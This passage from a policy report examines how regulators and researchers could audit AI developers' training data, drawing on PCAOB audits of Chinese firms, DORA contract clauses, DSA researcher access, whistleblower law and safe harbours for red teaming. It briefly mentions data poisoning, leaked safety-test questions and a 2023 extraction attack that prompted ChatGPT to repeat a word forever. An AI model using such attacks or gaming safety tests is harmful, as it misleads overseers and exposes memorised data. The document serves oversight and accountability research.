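In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected, including all four by KPMG Huazhen and three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. In each of the seven, the inspectors believed that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. This does not mean that the clients' accounts were false. Because the board picked the audits partly for their risk, the seven-in-eight rate is not an estimate for Chinese audits in general. The board said the results resembled those of other first-time inspections around the world.

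The PCAOB published these deficiencies, but the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the initial public report. The firm has a year to fix the problems, and if the firm does not, the board publishes the criticisms. A similar rule could work for poisoned training data, since it would give a developer time to repair a model and a reason not to delay.

The board then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the board revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration in July 2025 over audit work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies.

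In May 2025, 23 US state officials questioned whether inspections could be sufficient while China's government was working to obscure information about its companies (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials*, 2025). Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

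The law may also have a gap. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech given during the fourth year of the inspections, a PCAOB board member noted that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States that year. Accounting firms outside China audited most of them. The board can inspect those firms without Beijing's help, but the board member said the board would watch the practice closely.

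The agreement was still operating in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the country's securities regulator in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls the trip the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head. The board must consider at least once a year whether to issue new determinations.

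### Would DORA cover an AI developer?

DORA may already give some banks audit rights over AI developers. It defines technology services as digital and data services that a supplier provides "on an ongoing basis". Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* inserts this definition into the text. If a German bank sent loan applications to a model on Larkfield's servers, and assessing loans was a critical or important function, the bank's contract with Larkfield would probably have to include the Article 30 terms.

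It is less certain that the bank could use its audit rights to trace Larkfield's training data. Article 30 grants these rights as part of a right to monitor the supplier's performance. Poisoned data could make the model misjudge applicants, so a search for it should qualify. Larkfield might reply that the terms of its news licence are unrelated to performance. The bank's best answer would be that a court could order Larkfield to withdraw a model trained without permission, which would interrupt the bank's service.

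If the bank instead downloaded a model like Kimi K2.5 and ran it on its own computers, it might have no ongoing service and no contract with the developer that could include an audit clause.

### An audit clause for training data

Legislators could apply DORA's method to AI by requiring every data licence and joint development agreement to let the developer's external auditor and regulator inspect the contract, the data and the supplier's own records, in a secure environment if necessary. The effects would differ among Larkfield's suppliers.

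| Supplier | What the clause would open | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| News publisher | The licence, the archive and evidence of the publisher's rights | The publisher's contracts with freelance writers, unless they contained a similar clause |
| Staffing firm | The writers' names and working methods | Privacy law might restrict access to personal details |
| Base-model partner | The model and its training records | The partner's own suppliers might have to agree |
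| Owner of the chatbot | Little or nothing | Larkfield used the chatbot against its terms, so its owner never agreed to supply training data |

Such a clause would remove most limits on access but few on publication, because Article 30 gives clients no right to publish what they find. The publisher could still keep its name and price out of the auditor's public report. Legislators would have to decide separately which facts the public should learn.

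The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, which gave financial firms about two years to renegotiate their contracts before it applied. AI developers would need a similar period, and some licences would expire before it ended. A developer might have to delete the data when a licence expires, so the law should require the supplier to keep a copy or a fingerprint of each version it delivered.

Suppliers could reasonably object to the cost of audits, especially if dozens of developers each sent an auditor to the same newspaper. Pooled audits would help, since one auditor could check the newspaper's rights in its archive for all of them. But a large supplier might rather lose a small developer's business than open its records. Small American banks already have difficulties with their essential technology suppliers, and the OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, has asked for evidence about these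 difficulties.

### What AI suppliers have to lose

The financial rules work best when a company that refuses inspection stands to lose something valuable, officials can keep what they read confidential, and the rules apply to suppliers as well as their clients. AI regulation has some of these features.

| | EU AI Act | American state laws on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of market access | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Illinois can seek fines, but developers need no licence to sell |
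| Protection for secrets | Officials must keep trade secrets and business information confidential | Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests |
| Duties on suppliers | Only if the supplier is itself a developer that the Act covers | Only if the supplier is itself a developer that the law covers |

The largest gap is the lack of duties on suppliers, and an audit clause could fill much of it. The threat of losing market access is harder to copy from finance. China's government opened the audit files when Chinese companies risked losing their American listings. But Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress that they pay nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use. If the United States barred models whose developers refused inspection, those two companies would bear much of the cost, and the developers would lose no payments from them.

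The threat would be stronger against a developer that sells its model. A government could refuse to buy AI products from any company that kept its training records closed, or that built on a model from a developer that did. The two-year deadline in the Chinese audit law would be too long if it applied to each model separately, because a developer could replace the model before it expired. A law could avoid this by counting a developer's refusals across all its models.

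AI regulation also has no close equivalent of the PCAOB, which checks auditors' evidence as well as their conclusions. Someone who could read an AI auditor's work papers could see whether the auditor had examined Larkfield's licences or taken its word that they existed.

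## Vetted researchers and protected disclosures

The PCAOB's inspectors and the auditors under Illinois's law see confidential records because a statute gives them that job. University researchers and a developer's own employees have no such role. But EU law lets some researchers obtain unpublished data from the largest online services, and American law protects employees who disclose secrets to certain officials.

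### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) requires these companies to give vetted researchers access to unpublished data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure:

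1. A researcher applies through an online portal. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, needs the data and can protect it. It must also disclose who is funding the project and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or gives reasons for taking longer.
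3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the conditions of access. These can include an NDA or a secure environment.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
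5. A platform that still disagrees can request mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part. The platform can also go to court.

If everyone used the full time allowed, an application that ended in mediation would take about 33 weeks.

Under the Commission's rules, a platform can't refuse a researcher's request just because the data is commercially valuable. Commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for instance by adding confidentiality requirements.

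If the regulator requires a secure environment, the environment's operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access, guard against copying and provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms can't restrict which software the researchers use unless the reasoned request allows it, whereas the reviewers in *Bartz* had to ask Anthropic to install extra search tools.

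Researchers who get access must publish their results, while most of the auditors and inspectors in earlier sections have no right to publish theirs. The researchers may still be unable to show the underlying data to anyone who wants to check their work.

### No approvals by mid-September 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. That was still true on September 16, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research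 institute GESIS.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their application for TikTok data was rejected. They wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland's regulator decided the application because TikTok has its EU base there, and refused it on February 19, 2026.

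The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team members worked full time at two universities but failed to prove it because they submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their independence, security measures and need for the data, and a better explanation of what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application needs support from a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

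This team failed at the vetting stage, before TikTok could object that the data was secret. If regulators had approved no researchers by September, no platform could yet have raised a trade-secret objection to a reasoned request.

More disputes have arisen over public data, which researchers request directly from platforms under another part of Article 40. X has rejected about three-quarters of these requests, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to another conference report by Bruns. The Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that partly concerned access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes the decision as a guide to how the Commission interprets Article 40.

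### Could researchers request training data?

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to meet the additional obligations. Researchers should therefore be able to seek its data from about the end of December.

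The Commission's rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including records of content moderation, recommendations and tests of new features. The list does not mention AI training data, but it is not exhaustive. A researcher would have a reasonable case for seeing training data to find out whether poisoned documents had made ChatGPT repeat falsehoods about an election. Researchers can also study whether a company's measures against systemic risks work. If OpenAI relied on a safety-test score to show that its measures worked, researchers could ask whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

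A missing licence for a newspaper archive would be much harder to present as a systemic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the duty covers its search function and not the training of the model behind it.

The meaning of "data" could cause another dispute. The DSA never defines the word, and platforms interpret it narrowly as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). On that reading, a researcher might get a table of sources but not the licences or internal messages that explain how the company got those sources. Researchers must also work out what to ask for, and Weller called platforms' published data catalogues superficial.

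A supplier's NDA should be a smaller obstacle. Under the Irish statute, as consolidated in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the platform "shall provide access" once Ireland's regulator issues a reasoned request. This legal duty should trigger an ordinary compelled-disclosure clause. The supplier would depend on the platform to object for it, because the Commission's rules let only the platform request changes.

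Article 40 would help an auditor of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, only if Larkfield ran a service large enough for the Commission to designate. Even then, it would not help a commercial auditor, who could not claim to be independent of commercial interests.

### What American law lets employees report

Employees may already know what a vetted researcher would spend months trying to find out, but they have usually signed an NDA. American law limits how far employers can enforce these agreements, depending on whom the employee tells and why.

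| Law | Who can receive the report | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | A possible violation of securities law |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
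| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone in the company who can act on the report | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |

Section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It also covers secrets filed under seal in a lawsuit, but it doesn't mention breach of contract. Courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but this protection depends on a judge's view of public policy. California's general whistleblower law gives employees there firmer protection, because it forbids employers to prevent or punish reports to the government of any suspected violation of law.

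Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

SB 53 is specific to AI but protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who buys training data might not qualify. A federal bill would cover more people, including contractors, and would prevent employers from making them waive its protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, and it was still in committee at the end of that year.

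Suppose Larkfield states in its California training-data summary that it used no synthetic data, and an engineer knows about the chatbot's answers. The engineer could confidentially give the logs to the state attorney general as evidence of a suspected violation. Section 1833(b) covers any trade secret, whoever owns it, so neither Larkfield nor a supplier whose secrets appeared in the logs could win a trade-secret claim over that report. If Larkfield had also told investors that it had the right to use all its data, the engineer could go to the SEC.

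If Larkfield had only broken the chatbot's terms of service, the engineer would be in a weaker position, since a breach of contract is not necessarily a violation of law. In every case, the information would go to officials, who might never publish it.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards. They also alleged that OpenAI's ban on disparaging the company made no exception for reports of securities violations.

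If the allegations were accurate, the agreements would probably have breached Rule 21F-17 even if OpenAI had never enforced them, because an employee who reads such a clause may decide not to call the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It made that change after reports in May that departing employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had earned.

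The complaint concerned access to the government. Even a well-written exception for the SEC would not have clarified what employees could share with a private evaluator.

### The 2026 dismissals

That question arose after OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published its report in late August 2026. On October 1, Fox Business, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

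OpenAI told CBS News that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three denied this in an open letter on October 8 and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives more of each side's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied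 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The reported statements do not identify the information involved or the procedure that OpenAI says the researchers violated. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether someone disclosed a valuable secret or had an ordinary working conversation that OpenAI later decided was a violation. Neither account suggests that the information concerned training data.

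The laws in the table would probably not have protected disclosures to METR, because it is a private nonprofit, not a government official, a lawyer or the SEC, and it is not on SB 53's list of recipients. Section 1833(b) does cover reports that reach an official "indirectly", but the employee must make the disclosure in confidence and solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking, so it doesn't protect someone who tells an evaluator about a dangerous but lawful practice. Under the federal bill, an employee might argue that an evaluator whom the company had invited to investigate counted as someone in the company who could act on a report, but the evaluator's independence would weaken that argument.

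OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what reaches an evaluator. If each employee could decide what to hand over, the limits the company negotiated with METR would have little effect. But an employee whose job is to brief the evaluator needs to know what those limits are. The list of approved contacts in Apollo's later agreement restricts Apollo, but it may also protect the people on it, since OpenAI could not easily object to the mere fact that they talked to Apollo. OpenAI would still have to tell them which subjects and documents they could discuss.

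Legislators could protect employees' disclosures to qualified evaluators by adding those evaluators to the recipients covered by a law like SB 53. They would have to define who qualifies and require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Otherwise, an employee could give the company's methods to a rival's consultant and claim the disclosure was a safety report.

### Safe harbours for outside testing

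Outside researchers who test a model have not signed an employment agreement with the developer, but they have usually accepted its terms of service. These terms may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, even to test whether the safeguards work. A researcher who tries risks a lawsuit or a suspended account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments to protect research, including red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, and by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The second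 commitment matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues also proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every affected developer, because a weakness in one model often appears in others.

In their disclosure policies, OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research. These policies mainly cover conventional security flaws, such as a bug that exposes users' accounts, so they are narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research and adopted it for its own systems. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service.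 The safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company controls.

A safe harbour would make some provenance tests less risky. For instance, a developer might mistake the random prompts in Nikolić and colleagues' test for abuse.

Testing a model can occasionally recover some of its training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it produce text it had memorised. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 and gave OpenAI time to respond before they published. A safe harbour would protect researchers who did this in good faith, but the passages recovered in 2023 were a tiny part of the training data and came without any record of where OpenAI had got them.

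The developer's promise covers only what researchers do with a system they can already use. It does not require the developer to give them its dataset inventory, its licences or the name of its base model. It also cannot waive a supplier's rights, so the publisher could still object to a researcher publishing pages extracted from Larkfield's licensed news archive.
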